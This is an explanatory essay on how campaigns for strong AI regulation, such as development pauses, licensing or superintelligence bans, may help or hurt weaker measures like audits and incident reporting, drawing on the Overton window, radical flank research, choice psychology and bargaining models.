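# How demands for strong AI regulation affect the political chances of weaker measures

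## What counts as a strong or a weak demand, and what is the Overton window?

Proposals to regulate advanced artificial intelligence differ greatly in how much a company would have to change. Some would require a developer to publish a safety plan or report accidents, while others would require it to stop its most advanced work, temporarily or permanently. People who worry about the dangers of AI disagree about which proposals to campaign for, and much of the disagreement is about politics. A public demand for a ban might make a modest transparency law easier or harder to pass, or it might make no difference.

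A strong measure stops AI development or makes it wait for permission. A weaker measure lets development go on, under duties. The main proposals, roughly from lightest to heaviest:

| Proposal | What a developer would have to do | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Keep a promise it chose to make, with no legal penalty for breaking it | Not a rule |
| Disclosure | Publish facts about its models, its safety tests and its plans for handling risk | Weaker |
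| Incident reporting | Tell an authority when a system causes serious harm or comes close to it | Weaker |
| Audit | Let outsiders check whether its safety claims are true | Weaker |
| Shutdown capability | Keep a working way to switch a system off | Weaker |
| Licence | Get permission before it trains or releases a model | Strong |
| Compute cap | Keep every training run below a fixed amount of computation | Strong |
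| Pause | Stop training or deploying advanced systems until a date or a condition arrives | Strong |
| Permanent ban | Never build a given kind of system | Strong |

Licensing is the mildest demand that counts as strong. Under a licensing rule, a company has to wait for approval before it builds its next model, whereas under an audit rule it can build while the auditors work and pays a penalty if it cheats. The order within each group is only approximate, and the industry as a whole might object less to a licence that only two or three companies are large enough to need than to an audit duty that covers every company and carries heavy fines.

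Lawmakers often define which AI systems a law covers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in September 2026, sets a compute threshold and combines the two strongest demands in the table. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, developers would have to halt work on systems at or above 10^25 operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. Superintelligence, roughly AI that surpasses people in most fields or could disempower them, would remain banned after that.

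The word "moratorium" is confusing in this subject because it has two opposite meanings. A moratorium on AI development means companies pause that work, while a moratorium on state AI laws stops states from regulating, which leaves companies with fewer rules than they would otherwise face. The second kind is a form of preemption, meaning a federal rule that blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject. Someone who supports "the AI moratorium" could be on either side of the argument, so "development pause" is the safer name for a halt to development.

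### Feasible for whom, and by when?

Political feasibility is the chance that a measure is adopted within a stated time, given who must agree to it. People who call a measure unrealistic often leave out both the date and the list of people. For example, The Standard notes that the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. That makes a federal licence unlikely while the administration lasts, but it is little evidence of what a state legislature, or Congress under another president, would do. When Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote that a pause and a superintelligence ban should top the Democratic agenda "on day 1", she presumably meant a day when Democrats hold power. A sceptic who replies that the present government would never sign such a law is judging its chances at a different time and with different people in office.

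The people whose agreement matters fall into three audiences (the public, legislators and the industry), and they can move independently.

In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Holly Elmore recalls that when she began organising PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, the AI safety experts around her in Berkeley told her that a pause was all but impossible, both technically and politically. This puzzled her, because the idea had polled well after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. The experts answered that the issue wasn't salient, meaning that people would say yes to a pollster but didn't care enough for a politician to notice. Elmore is an advocate recalling an argument that she thinks she has since won, which makes her account somewhat less reliable. Even so, support in a poll is separate from votes in a legislature,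 and salience is one of the links between them.

Her evidence that opinion has since moved shows how easy it is to confuse the audiences. She says that Americans now rank AI danger above abortion or guns, which would partly answer the salience objection if it holds up. She also cites Mitt Romney, who called the risk of extinction from AI the country's most urgent priority, and a former White House AI adviser who had become more sympathetic to the case for stopping, but both men had left office. Her remaining example, the White House's use of export controls to cut off access to an Anthropic model, did not require a vote in Congress. All of this may be good evidence that the mood has changed, but it is weak evidence of what a majority of sitting legislators would pass.

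Companies can't vote, but they can lobby, sue, threaten to move, or adopt a practice before any law requires it. Their resistance to a licensing requirement could harden while public support for it grows. A law that most voters like and most companies hate has quite different prospects from one that voters barely notice and companies already comply with.

### Joseph Overton's cardboard slider

Campaigners who discuss these prospects nearly always invoke the Overton window, the range of policies that a politician can support at a given time without serious political damage. The idea comes from Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the mid-1990s, he needed to explain to donors why they should fund a think tank when it passes no laws and elects nobody.

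In an interview published by the Mackinac Center, his colleagues recall that his answer was a mock-up of a brochure with a sliding cardboard window. The brochure proved too expensive to produce. Michigan Capitol Confidential describes an earlier sketch. Overton had written tax rates from 0 to 100 per cent down the side of a legal pad and covered them with a piece of plastic that showed only 30 to 60, the rates a politician would consider. Anyone who wanted a rate of 20 per cent first had to slide the plastic up until it showed 20 to 50.

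Overton called this the window of political possibilities. After he died in a plane crash in 2003, his colleagues named the idea after him. The Center's first article on it for general readers was Russell (2006). Overton never wrote the idea down, as Laura Marsh points out in The New Republic, so we know what he meant only from other people, mainly Joseph Lehman, the Center's president.

The Overton window model orders every possible policy on an issue from the least government intervention to the most. At any moment, politicians who want to be re-elected can safely support only a range of neighbouring policies, called the window. They choose within it even if they privately prefer a policy outside it. By the Mackinac Center's own account, politicians are more followers than leaders, and the window moves mainly as values and norms slowly evolve in the rest of society. Lehman (2009) writes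 that social change comes first, then political change, then policy change, and calls a politician who moves the window alone "a rare and special case".

Overton's favourite example was schooling in Michigan. Russell writes that in the 1980s a politician there could propose small changes to the rules on home schooling, but not charter schools. As parents learned of alternatives elsewhere, home schooling and charter schools both became safe to support. The other edge of the window also moved, and proposing to take those freedoms away became risky. The Mackinac Center (2025) gives drunk driving as another example. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, and after decades of advocacy all 50 states have tough penalties that hardly any politician would dare to weaken. The window can also move quickly. *The Overton Window*, Lehman's article in the Daily Wire, describes how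 the COVID-19 pandemic made closures and mask mandates acceptable almost overnight.

Under the Center's definition, the window depends on what politicians "believe they can support and still win re-election", according to a passage from its website quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window*. Those beliefs can be wrong. If legislators underestimate public support for a pause, the window in this sense is narrower than public opinion would allow, and it could widen without any voters changing their minds.

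People also usually find the window's edges by circular reasoning. The Center infers that a school policy is outside the window because virtually no politician endorses it, then explains the lack of endorsements by saying that the policy is outside. Lehman concedes in the Daily Wire that the edges are a judgement call. Counting a bill's supporters at least gives an independent measure. Pulse Uganda's *How the politically unthinkable can become mainstream*, a reprint of a New York Times article, does this for Medicare for All, Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for public health insurance, which had no Senate co-sponsors in 2013 and 16 four years later. According to the article, even a shift in the window doesn't mean that the policy will become law. The existence of a bill to ban superintelligence also doesn't place a ban inside the window, since Lehman's model allows for politicians who support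 a policy outside it and suffer for it at the next election.

Marsh makes a deeper objection, arguing that a polarised country has one window for the Republican base and another for Democrats, but no national window. If she is right, whether an AI pause is "in the Overton window" depends on which group's window is meant.

### What popular use added

Most people who now talk of shifting the Overton window mean demanding something outside the window to stretch it in that direction. An early and influential statement of this idea is a Daily Kos post of May 2006, in which a progressive blogger urged Democrats to learn from a piece by the conservative writer Joshua Treviño on how an idea climbs from "unthinkable" through "radical", "acceptable", "sensible" and "popular" to "policy". The blogger concluded that one side wins by arguing for extreme positions, accepting some criticism for it, and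 letting its older radical positions look moderate by comparison. Rachel Maddow gave television viewers much the same account, in a clip replayed in *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy*, from the radio programme On the Media. After somebody floats a "super nuts" idea, she said, slightly less nuts ones start to look acceptable.

Lehman answers in the same programme that this is a misunderstanding. He says the Overton window is a model of how ideas and policies change, "not a negotiating technique."

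The Center's practice blurs his distinction a little. The Center says openly that it uses the window to help promote its own policies, and Marsh reports that Overton thought it more effective to argue for an "unthinkable" idea than for small changes to an accepted one. So both camps would tell a campaigner to ask for things that politicians can't yet support, but they disagree about why this works. For Russell and Lehman, it works by persuading people to accept the distant policy. In Maddow's version, the extreme proposal needn't persuade anybody, because its purpose is to make the next proposal look more acceptable by comparison.

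The activist Sean McElwee gave On the Media an example of the popular version. He wanted left-wing Democrats to introduce a bill abolishing the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, so that reporters would describe a centrist bill to restrain the agency as the compromise. Once abolition had become mainstream, he would ask for something further left. He also warned that saying extreme things is no substitute for organising people who will turn up to a protest.

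If Lehman is right, a campaign for an AI pause changes politics by persuading people to support a pause, or at least to share the worry behind it, and polls on the pause should show this. If Maddow is right, the campaign could improve an incident-reporting law's chances without any change in support for a pause.

### Radical flanks, agendas and tactics

The Overton window concerns policies. Scholars of social movements study a related effect among groups, which they call the radical flank effect. It is the positive or negative effect of a movement's more radical part on support for its moderate part or on the moderates' success. Jo Freeman used the phrase "radical flank" in 1975 to describe how revolutionary women's groups made other feminist organisations look respectable. Herbert Haines named the effect and began its systematic study. In his work on the US civil rights movement, he found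 that moderate Black organisations received more money as radical ones emerged. A moderate group can gain money, members or meetings with officials in this way even if the range of acceptable policies does not change.

"Radical" has two meanings here, and the difference matters a great deal for AI. A group can be radical in its agenda, meaning what it demands, or in its tactics, meaning how it presses the demand. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, treat the two as separate features of a faction. This separation is necessary because any combination can occur. For example, people may block a motorway to ask for a small rise in a subsidy, or use a polite petition to ask for the end of an industry.

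Most campaigns for an AI pause, like the petition, make a radical demand by lawful and peaceful means, such as open letters, lobbying and bills in Congress. We therefore can't assume that findings about roadblocks and broken windows apply to them, whether those findings show that such tactics help or hurt. The public may dislike a group that damages property solely because of the damage, in which case the dislike isn't evidence of how the public reacts to a senator who proposes a ban.

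Agenda and tactics are not always easy to separate, however. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, a paper reporting three experiments, defines extreme tactics as actions that are highly counter-normative, disruptive or harmful to others. Its examples are blocking traffic, damaging property and inflammatory rhetoric. By that standard, a pause campaign that never breaks a law could still use extreme tactics if its speakers used inflammatory rhetoric about the people who build AI.

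## How could a strong demand help or hurt a weaker one?

A campaign for a ban can affect a transparency bill only by changing what someone does. For example, a legislator might vote differently, a company might drop its opposition, or a volunteer might spend their time on something else. People who argue about whether strong demands help tend not to specify whose behavior would change. This makes their disagreements hard to settle, because the same demand can push voters and companies in opposite directions.

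### Contrast and assimilation

Contrast affects people who judge a bill by comparing it with other proposals they have heard of. Suppose regulations are scored for strictness, starting at 0 for no rules, and an audit bill scores 3. If the strictest proposal in public discussion scores 5, the bill is 60% of the way to the strict end. If a campaign group then starts demanding a ban, which scores 10, the same bill is only 30% of the way there, and some voters and legislators who thought it rather strict may come to see it as mild.

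Contrast only works on someone who has heard of the ban and who judges bills by their place in the range. A company lawyer working out what the audits will cost does not judge this way, so contrast probably does little to reduce the industry's opposition. Opponents of regulation can also use contrast. If they demand something at −5, such as preemption of existing state rules, the same audit bill is 80% of the way up a range from −5 to 5.

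There is decent psychological evidence for contrast effects, at least in shopping. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky asked students to choose between computers with more memory and cheaper ones with less. Students who had first seen pairs in which extra memory was expensive chose more memory 52% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had first seen pairs in which it was cheap. The earlier pairs were no longer available, so they are a fair analogy for a ban that people have read about but that isn't up for a vote.

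Some of that is sensible learning about prices. But the students did something similar with gifts that combined cash and coupons for books or CDs, even though the earlier pairs gave them no reason to value a coupon differently. After seeing pairs in which an extra coupon meant $5 less cash, 73% took the gift with more cash, compared with 47% after pairs in which it meant $15 less.

In these experiments, the contrast is between rates of exchange (dollars per unit of memory). By analogy, a ban makes an audit law look attractive if the ban seems to cause a large economic loss for each bit of safety it adds. Someone convinced that a ban would make AI much safer at a tolerable economic cost might think the audit law adds too little safety for its cost. So this kind of contrast should help the weaker law most among people the ban campaign has failed to persuade.

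Assimilation is the opposite reaction. A legislator groups the ban and the audit bill together as things that people frightened of AI want, so the bill seems closer to the ban. Contrast extends the range she judges the bill against, while assimilation shifts where she places the bill within that range. If she gives the ban a quarter of the weight when guessing where the bill "really" stands, she places it at 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.75. That is about 48% of the longer range, which still looks milder than the original 60%. The bill looks stricter than it did before only if she gives the ban more than three-sevenths of the weight. These weights are invented, but they show that both effects can occur in the same person and that the direction of the net effect isn't obvious in advance. Survey experiments have tried to measure the net effect for real policies.

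People with little time to read a bill are the most likely to assimilate it to a stronger demand. A legislative aide with forty bills to review may judge each one by its supporters. If the same organisations and donors back both the weaker and the stronger proposal, and use the same phrases for both, she has some reason to treat them as one programme. Opponents have a strong incentive to encourage this, because it is much easier to attack an incident-reporting bill as a step towards banning computers than to explain what is wrong with reporting incidents.

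### The middle option

The compromise effect is a preference for the middle option in a set. Simonson and Tversky explain it by loss aversion, the tendency to give disadvantages more weight than advantages of the same size. Their example is a shopper who compares three video recorders. The best one is much more expensive than the worst, but also much higher in quality. The middle one has only small disadvantages compared with either, so a shopper who gives disadvantages extra weight tends to prefer it. Someone choosing between no law, an audit law and a ban might prefer the audit law for the same reason.

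Sharpe, Staelin and Huber found the effect in soft drinks, where people chose larger drinks after the researchers added an even larger size to the menu. In *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect*, Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt (2011) pooled 83 comparisons from 13 studies. On average, adding an extreme option increased the share of the option that became the middle one, mostly at the expense of the option at the other end, though the results depended heavily on how researchers had set up the choice. They found no sign that the distance of the extreme option mattered. We shouldn't assume this carries over to politics, but if it does, a demand for licensing would help an audit bill as much as a demand for a permanent ban would, presumably with less risk of assimilation.

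The effect also depends on which other options are being considered. If the choices are no law, an audit law and a licence requirement, the audit law is the middle option. Adding a ban puts the licence requirement in the middle too, and some support may then move from audits to licences. That shift would please people who want licences but hurt the audit law's chances.

The larger difficulty is that legislators seldom choose among several bills at once. On the floor, they vote yes or no on one. If the compromise effect operates at all, it probably does so earlier, when a committee chair or a governor's staff decide which of several bills to move forward, and only if they see the ban as an option. A customer can buy the giant drink if she wants it, but a committee chair may be certain that the ban will fail and leave it out of the comparison.

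### Asking for too much first

Campaigners sometimes defend extreme demands by citing the door-in-the-face technique from sales psychology. Someone asks for something large, expects a refusal, and then asks for the smaller thing they wanted all along. If this works in politics, even a demand that everyone knows is hopeless could be useful, because the technique only requires the target to refuse it.

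In the original experiment, published in 1975, Robert Cialdini and his colleagues asked 72 students at Arizona State University to take a group of young delinquents on a two-hour trip to the zoo. They had first asked some of the students to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre every week for two years, and those students had declined. These students agreed to the zoo trip much more often than students who heard only the small request. Cialdini attributed this to reciprocity. The requester appears to have made a concession, so the other person feels obliged to make one in return.

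The finding has held up better than many from its period. *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, 2021) reports a repeat of the experiment that got similar rates of agreement. The team approached 410 people on the University of Cologne campus, according to Oliver Genschow's SPSP article *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time?* A comparison group heard another small request before the zoo trip request and agreed less often than those who had refused the large request, so being asked twice doesn't explain the result.

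Across the whole literature, the effect is small. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), a meta-analysis, gives an average correlation of 0.14 between using the technique and getting people to agree, and of 0.08 between using it and getting them to do what was asked. If half of all the people approached said yes, a correlation of 0.14 would mean that about 57% said yes when the technique was used and 43% when it wasn't. For 0.08, the figures would be 54% and 46%. The smaller effect on what people actually do matters to anyone who hopes to use the technique on politicians.

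The technique can also backfire. Marlone Henderson, a psychologist quoted in UT Austin's *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013), says that people who think in abstract terms may conclude from their own refusal that they are not generous, and then turn down further requests. By analogy, a senator who has publicly voted against a pause may start to see and advertise herself as an opponent of AI regulation.

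The best reason to doubt that the technique helps AI laws is that different groups usually make the two requests. If PauseAI asks for a pause and another organisation then asks for transparency, the second organisation hasn't conceded anything, so a legislator who refused PauseAI has no concession to return. Snyder and Cunningham (1975) tested a similar situation in *To comply or not comply*. Some people first received a large request, some a small one, and some none. When a different public service organisation then asked them to answer 30 questions, 21.9% agreed after the large request, 51.9% after the small one, and 33.3% with no earlier request.

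This is a single experiment from half a century ago. The second request always came from a new organisation, so the results can't establish that the change of organisation caused the drop. They do fit the reciprocity explanation, though, since it implies that a large request from somebody else shouldn't help. A single group could make both requests by demanding a ban and then settling for audits, but it would have to persuade legislators that it was really giving something up, and its supporters would have to tolerate the compromise.

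### The threat of something worse

A strong demand can also affect a weaker one's chances in bargaining, by frightening the industry. This reasoning comes from the agenda-setter model in Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), which they wrote with local school budgets in mind. In the model, an official who wants the largest possible budget proposes one figure, which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fall-back level that the official doesn't control.

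The official has more power when that fall-back is worse for the voter. As Romer and Rosenthal put it, "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat". A voter who would like to spend 5, and dislikes overspending and underspending equally, will accept anything up to 10 if rejection means spending 0, but at most 6 if rejection means spending 4.

Oregon later provided a good test. The amount a school district could raise without asking the voters, its fall-back, depended on its spending in 1916, so for many districts it was very low or zero. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the guarantee sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fall-back.

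In an AI version of this example, a legislator offering a weak law takes the place of the school official, and an industry with enough influence to block it takes the place of the voters. The fall-back is whatever happens if the industry blocks the law, and a campaign for a strong law can make the industry fear that outcome more.

Suppose regulation runs from 0 to 10. The status quo is 1, the weak law is at 2 and the strong law is at 9. The industry wants 0 and counts its loss as the distance from 0. If it accepts the weak law, it loses 2. If it blocks everything, the strong law passes later with probability p, and otherwise the status quo continues. Its expected loss from blocking is

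9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p.

The status quo costs the industry 1 unit, the weak law 2 and the strong law 9. If the industry rejects the weak law, it faces the strong law with probability p, so its expected cost is 1 + 8p. It therefore accepts the weak law only if p is at least 1/8.

If p is zero, blocking costs the industry 1 and accepting costs it 2, so it blocks. A demand that nobody believes can pass therefore does not help in bargaining, however extreme it is. Only the industry's own belief matters, so a pause that polls well adds nothing to p if every lobbyist thinks it has no chance, and a bluff works as well as a real threat if it frightens the lobbyists.

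Campaigners usually can't make up for a low chance of success by demanding something more drastic. Suppose the threat is a licensing law that would cost the industry 6 and has a one-in-four chance of passing. Blocking the weak law then has an expected cost of 1 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.25, and the industry accepts the weak law. If the threat is instead a total ban that would cost 10 and has a one-in-twenty chance, the expected cost of blocking is only 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, and the industry blocks the weak law.

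The example treats losses as proportional to distance, which may be wrong for a company that a ban would put out of business. Such a company might accept the weak law even if the probability of a ban were well below 1/8, though the probability would still have to be above zero.

### If the weak law is a first step

So far, accepting the weak law has made the strong one go away. The industry may suspect the reverse, that a reporting law will create an agency, the agency will ask for more powers, and a licence will follow. This is the slippery-slope fear. Let r be the probability that the weak law leads on to the strong one. Accepting then costs

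2(1 − r) + 9r = 2 + 7r.

At p = 0.25, blocking costs 3. The industry accepts only if 2 + 7r is at most 3, so r can be at most 1/7, or about 14%. The limit for other values of p is (8p − 1)/7:

| Chance of the strong law if the industry blocks (p) | Highest r at which it accepts the weak law |
|---|---|
| 5% | It always blocks |
| 12.5% | 0% |
| 25% | 14% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 75% | 71% |

In every row where the industry might accept the weak law, r has to be lower than p, because the industry accepts the weak law only if that law makes the strong one less likely.

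How advocates describe a modest bill therefore matters. They may call it a first step to keep their more ambitious supporters on board, and the description may be true, but it raises the industry's estimate of r. At p = 0.25, a rise in r from 10% to 20% is enough to move the industry from acceptance to opposition. Legislators can't easily reverse this by promising to stop at 2, because a later legislature is free to go further.

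Some theory supports this fear. Romer and Rosenthal studied only a single vote, but *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a legislature in which one person makes a series of proposals, each adjusted to the policy the last vote left in place. In this model, the proposer ends up with her favourite outcome wherever policy started, even though voters foresee her later proposals and she can't commit to them in advance.

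Their result requires that the proposer can keep assembling new majorities by offering different trades, which is possible when policy has many dimensions. It wouldn't hold on a single line like the one in the example, where no proposal can pull a majority away from the middle voter's favourite point. AI law looks more like the case with many dimensions, since it involves separate questions about liability, testing, chips and open models. But no one person controls the agenda of the US Congress for long.

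By the same arithmetic, the industry's interests conflict with those of the strong law's supporters. Suppose these campaigners want regulation at 9 and also count their loss as distance from their preferred level. Blocking the weak law leads to an expected level of 1 + 8p, and accepting it leads to 2 + 7r. The industry prefers the option with the lower expected level, while the campaigners prefer the higher. If the two sides agree about p and r, the campaigners should want any weak law that the industry is glad to accept to fail. Such a law can still pass, because many legislators and moderate groups want something near 2 for its own sake. It can even please everybody if the industry believes r is small while the campaigners believe it is large, in which case the campaigners would do well not to reveal their belief. Whether weak laws in fact lead to stronger ones or crowd them out is a separate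 question.

### Attention, opponents and Saturdays

A demand with no chance of passing can still put AI in the news. Journalists cover the call for a ban, constituents start asking about AI, and legislators look for something they can say they have done. If a modest bill is already drafted, some of them will sign on to it, including some who think the ban is absurd. People have to talk about the ban for this to work, but they don't have to like it. This is a more direct answer to the salience objection Elmore encountered in Berkeley than to any question about bargaining.

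However, a legislator who feels pressure to do something about AI could respond with a bill on deepfakes or children's chatbots, and leave audits of the most advanced models alone. Whether attention to AI helps a particular measure depends on someone having a suitable bill ready and being present when legislators decide what to pursue.

A strong demand can also provoke counter-mobilisation. A company that would have ignored a reporting bill may hire lobbyists when it hears talk of a ban, and so may investors and developers whom the reporting rules would never have covered. This can undo the bargaining advantage described above. At p = 0.25, with no slippery slope, the industry loses 3 if it simply blocks the weak law and 2 if it accepts it. If the industry can also fund a campaign that drives p down to zero, it loses 1 plus the cost of the campaign when it blocks. It will therefore pay for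 the campaign and block the weak law if the campaign costs less than one unit.

The threat of a strong law helps a weaker measure only while the industry finds it harder to remove the threat than to accept the weaker measure. Federal preemption could make the threat easy to remove, since a single federal law could end the danger of strong laws in fifty states. Lobbyists hired to fight a proposed pause also tend to stay after the proposal fails, and the industry can then use them against the next audit bill at little extra cost. The harm might therefore appear a year or two after the demand that caused it.

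Finally, a strong demand can hurt a weaker one by straining the coalition that supports regulation. Donors, staff and volunteers have limited time, and campaigning for a ban leaves them less of it to work on the details of an audit clause. Sympathetic legislators can press their party leaders for only so many things in a session. Moderate groups may spend some of their time explaining to officials that they are not the ones who want the ban. If the disagreement becomes public, undecided legislators have an excuse to wait until the experts agree.

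How many supporters a strong campaign takes from a weaker one depends on whether the two draw on the same people. Someone who joined a protest because she wants AI stopped might never have volunteered for a campaign on incident reporting, in which case the moderates lose nothing. Haines's findings on civil rights donations suggest that a radical group doesn't necessarily take money from moderate groups either. Losing legislators' votes is more damaging. If a few legislators who favour a ban refuse to support an audit bill because they think it would reduce the pressure for stronger action, and the bill needed their votes, the demand for a ban will have defeated the bill even without industry opposition.

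## What do experiments with the public show?

Researchers have shown thousands of ordinary people a radical group or policy and then asked what they think of a moderate one, which is a fair test of contrast and assimilation. These experiments used movements and policies unrelated to AI, but they are the closest evidence available. The bargaining arguments have no direct test of this kind, because senators and company lobbyists rarely take part in experiments.

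### Radical groups and their moderate neighbours

Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,772 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Participants read about one activist group, answered questions about it, and then read about a second, moderate group in the same movement. Everyone read the same description of the second group, but the researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four descriptions of the first, which combined moderate or radical demands with moderate or radical tactics.

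The first experiment (1,116 people) was about animal rights. In the moderate version, the first group wanted better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating, and in the radical version, it wanted to end all human use of animal products. Its peaceful activists held marches and teach-ins, while its radical ones blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. The second experiment (1,656 people) was about climate change. The moderate demand was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years, and the radical demand was to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. The radical activists damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

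Average support for the moderate second group was as follows:

| First group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demand, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

When the first group used radical tactics, support for the moderate second group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second, if we ignore the first group's demands. This effect is small, about 0.14 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much answers vary between people) in both experiments. As contrast predicts, participants also rated the second group's own tactics as less radical, even though its description hadn't changed.

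Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the second group in either experiment. They led people to identify more with that group in the animal rights study, but not in the climate study.

The most relevant comparison for a lawful campaign to pause AI is between the first and third rows, where the tactics are peaceful and only the demand differs. The moderate group did slightly better next to the radical demand in both experiments, by 0.22 points out of 7 and 1.75 out of 100, but these differences could easily be chance. If the four versions had about equal numbers of readers, the 95% confidence intervals run from roughly −0.1 to 0.5 points in the first experiment and from −2 to 5.5 in the second. These results are consistent with no effect or with one as large as that of radical tactics, but not with serious damage to the moderates.

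Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics mattered more than demands because the public trusts actions more than mission statements, which organisations write to make themselves look good. Perhaps the radical demands also weren't radical enough. In the climate study, participants rated the radical tactics about 46 points more radical than the peaceful ones, but the radical demand only 26 points more radical than the moderate one. A demand as shocking as stone-throwing might have produced a clearer contrast.

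The radical demand reduced support for the group that made it. In the animal rights study, support for that group was 2.53 when it made the radical demand and 4.46 when it made the moderate one. That drop is about twice the one caused by radical tactics, which lowered the group's support from 3.94 to 2.99. Even so, the radical demand didn't make people less supportive of the moderate group they read about next.

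*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, in which people who read about radical protesters identified with them less than others did with moderate protesters, and supported them less as a result. Feinberg and his colleagues call this problem the activist's dilemma, because the actions that attract attention and put pressure on institutions also reduce public support. A pause campaign that stays peaceful avoids this problem with its tactics, but the animal rights figures suggest that its demand may create a similar one.

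Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design might favour contrast. Participants encountered the two groups within minutes of each other, which made them easy to compare. If weeks had passed, participants might have remembered only that activists of this sort are extreme, and judged the moderates the same way. The experiments also included no attempt to link the two groups, as opponents of regulation would, and the researchers accept that a convincing attempt could shrink the benefit or turn it into harm.

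The benefit went to an organisation, and the experiments give no sign that it extended to policy, which is a more important limitation for legislation. In the animal rights study, radical tactics didn't change answers to wider questions, such as whether people meant to eat less meat. In the climate study, radical tactics didn't lower support for climate policies, but Simpson and colleagues don't report that they raised it. A moderate AI group could gain goodwill from the presence of a more radical group without its audit bill becoming more popular.

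### A similar experiment in two countries

Dasch and colleagues ran their two experiments before Simpson and colleagues had published, so the experiments are an independent check on the effect of tactics. They don't test the effect of demands, because all the groups in each experiment wanted the same thing.

In the first experiment, 485 people in Britain read an invented newspaper article about a university that had cut back on sustainable catering. A moderate group protested with a peaceful demonstration and an email to staff and students. In one version, a second group was also peaceful. In another, it harassed people who showed no interest in its petition, and a security guard was injured at its demonstration. Support for the moderate group was 3.36 out of 7 when the second group was peaceful and 4.12 when it was violent, a gain of half a standard deviation.

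In the second experiment, 455 Americans read an article about a campaign to ban fracking in Uintah County. Support for the moderates rose much less this time, from 3.56 to 3.83, which could be chance. Support clearly changed only for the violent group, which scored 2.70 when both groups in the article were violent and 1.91 when the other group was moderate.

One explanation from Dasch and colleagues is that the American article described the two groups as a single movement that had split over tactics, whereas the British article mentioned no shared history. If so, moderate AI organisations that share founders or donors with pause groups should expect less benefit than those seen as separate. But the two experiments also differed in country, issue and recruitment website, so the explanation is only a guess.

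The results may not conflict. The American gain was about 0.16 of a standard deviation, almost the same as in Simpson and colleagues' experiments. With about 150 readers for each version of the article, a study would miss an effect of that size more than half the time. Dasch and colleagues also suspect that they had too few participants, and they found a significant gain among Americans who were sympathetic to environmentalism. On this reading, the large British gain is the outlier, and the best estimate we have is that a group benefits slightly from another group's radical tactics.

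All four experiments measured what people said immediately after reading a short text. Surveys taken around the time of real protests, such as Just Stop Oil's, are a better guide to slower reactions.

### Adding an extreme policy to the list

The political scientist Simonovits tested the popular version of the Overton window more literally, by changing which policies people saw. Reason's *How Political Extremism Sways Presidential Elections and Public Policy* reports that about 4,000 people took surveys on immigration, welfare, abortion and the minimum wage. Each survey had a moderate liberal and a moderate conservative option, and some participants also saw an extreme option.

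For the minimum wage, the moderate options were to raise the federal rate to $10.10 or keep it at $7.25. The extreme ones were to raise it to $15.10 or cut it to $5.10. When people saw only the two moderate options, $10.10 was the highest figure. When $15.10 was added, $10.10 was only about 36% of the way from $7.25 to $15.10.

Participants who saw an extreme option rated the moderate option on that side as more centrist. They also became more likely to prefer it to the other side's moderate option. This happened for both liberal and conservative policies, though Reason described the effects as "relatively small".

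The moderate policy benefited from comparison with the extreme one, although participants' own positions on the issues didn't detectably change. This favours Maddow's account of the Overton window over Lehman's, at least within a survey.

The two designs asked people to judge different things, which helps explain why an extreme policy helped a moderate one here, while a radical demand had no significant effect in Simpson and colleagues' experiments. Simonovits's participants compared policies on an obvious scale, such as a wage in dollars. Simpson and colleagues' participants judged an organisation from a paragraph about its activities. In the climate study, the moderate group worked on public education, local training and lobbying, and it's not clear where educating the public belongs on a scale that runs from ending fossil fuels in 15 years to ending them in one. Without a common scale,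 a more extreme demand can't easily make a milder one look central.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. Simonovits asked which of two moderate policies people preferred, and if that preference is close, a small change in how centrist each policy looks can reverse it. Simpson and colleagues asked how much people supported one group, without offering a rival group as an alternative.

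Both results can therefore hold for AI. A newspaper chart that ranks incident reporting, audits, licensing and a ban by strictness resembles Simonovits's surveys, and it might make audits look moderate. A news story about a protest outside an AI company resembles Simpson and colleagues' experiments, and the protesters' exact demand might do little to help an audit group that readers hear of later. However, Simonovits's participants chose between two options that were both still possible, which legislators seldom do.

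The same pattern appears with politicians. In *The Interdependence of Perceived Ideological Positions*, Waismel-Manor and Simonovits report three experiments within Israeli opinion surveys before the 2009 and 2015 elections. Voters consistently saw a candidate as more centrist when a more extreme one stood next to that candidate on the political spectrum. In *Extreme Candidates as the Beneficent Spoiler*, Wang and Chen found support for this idea in the United States and Taiwan.

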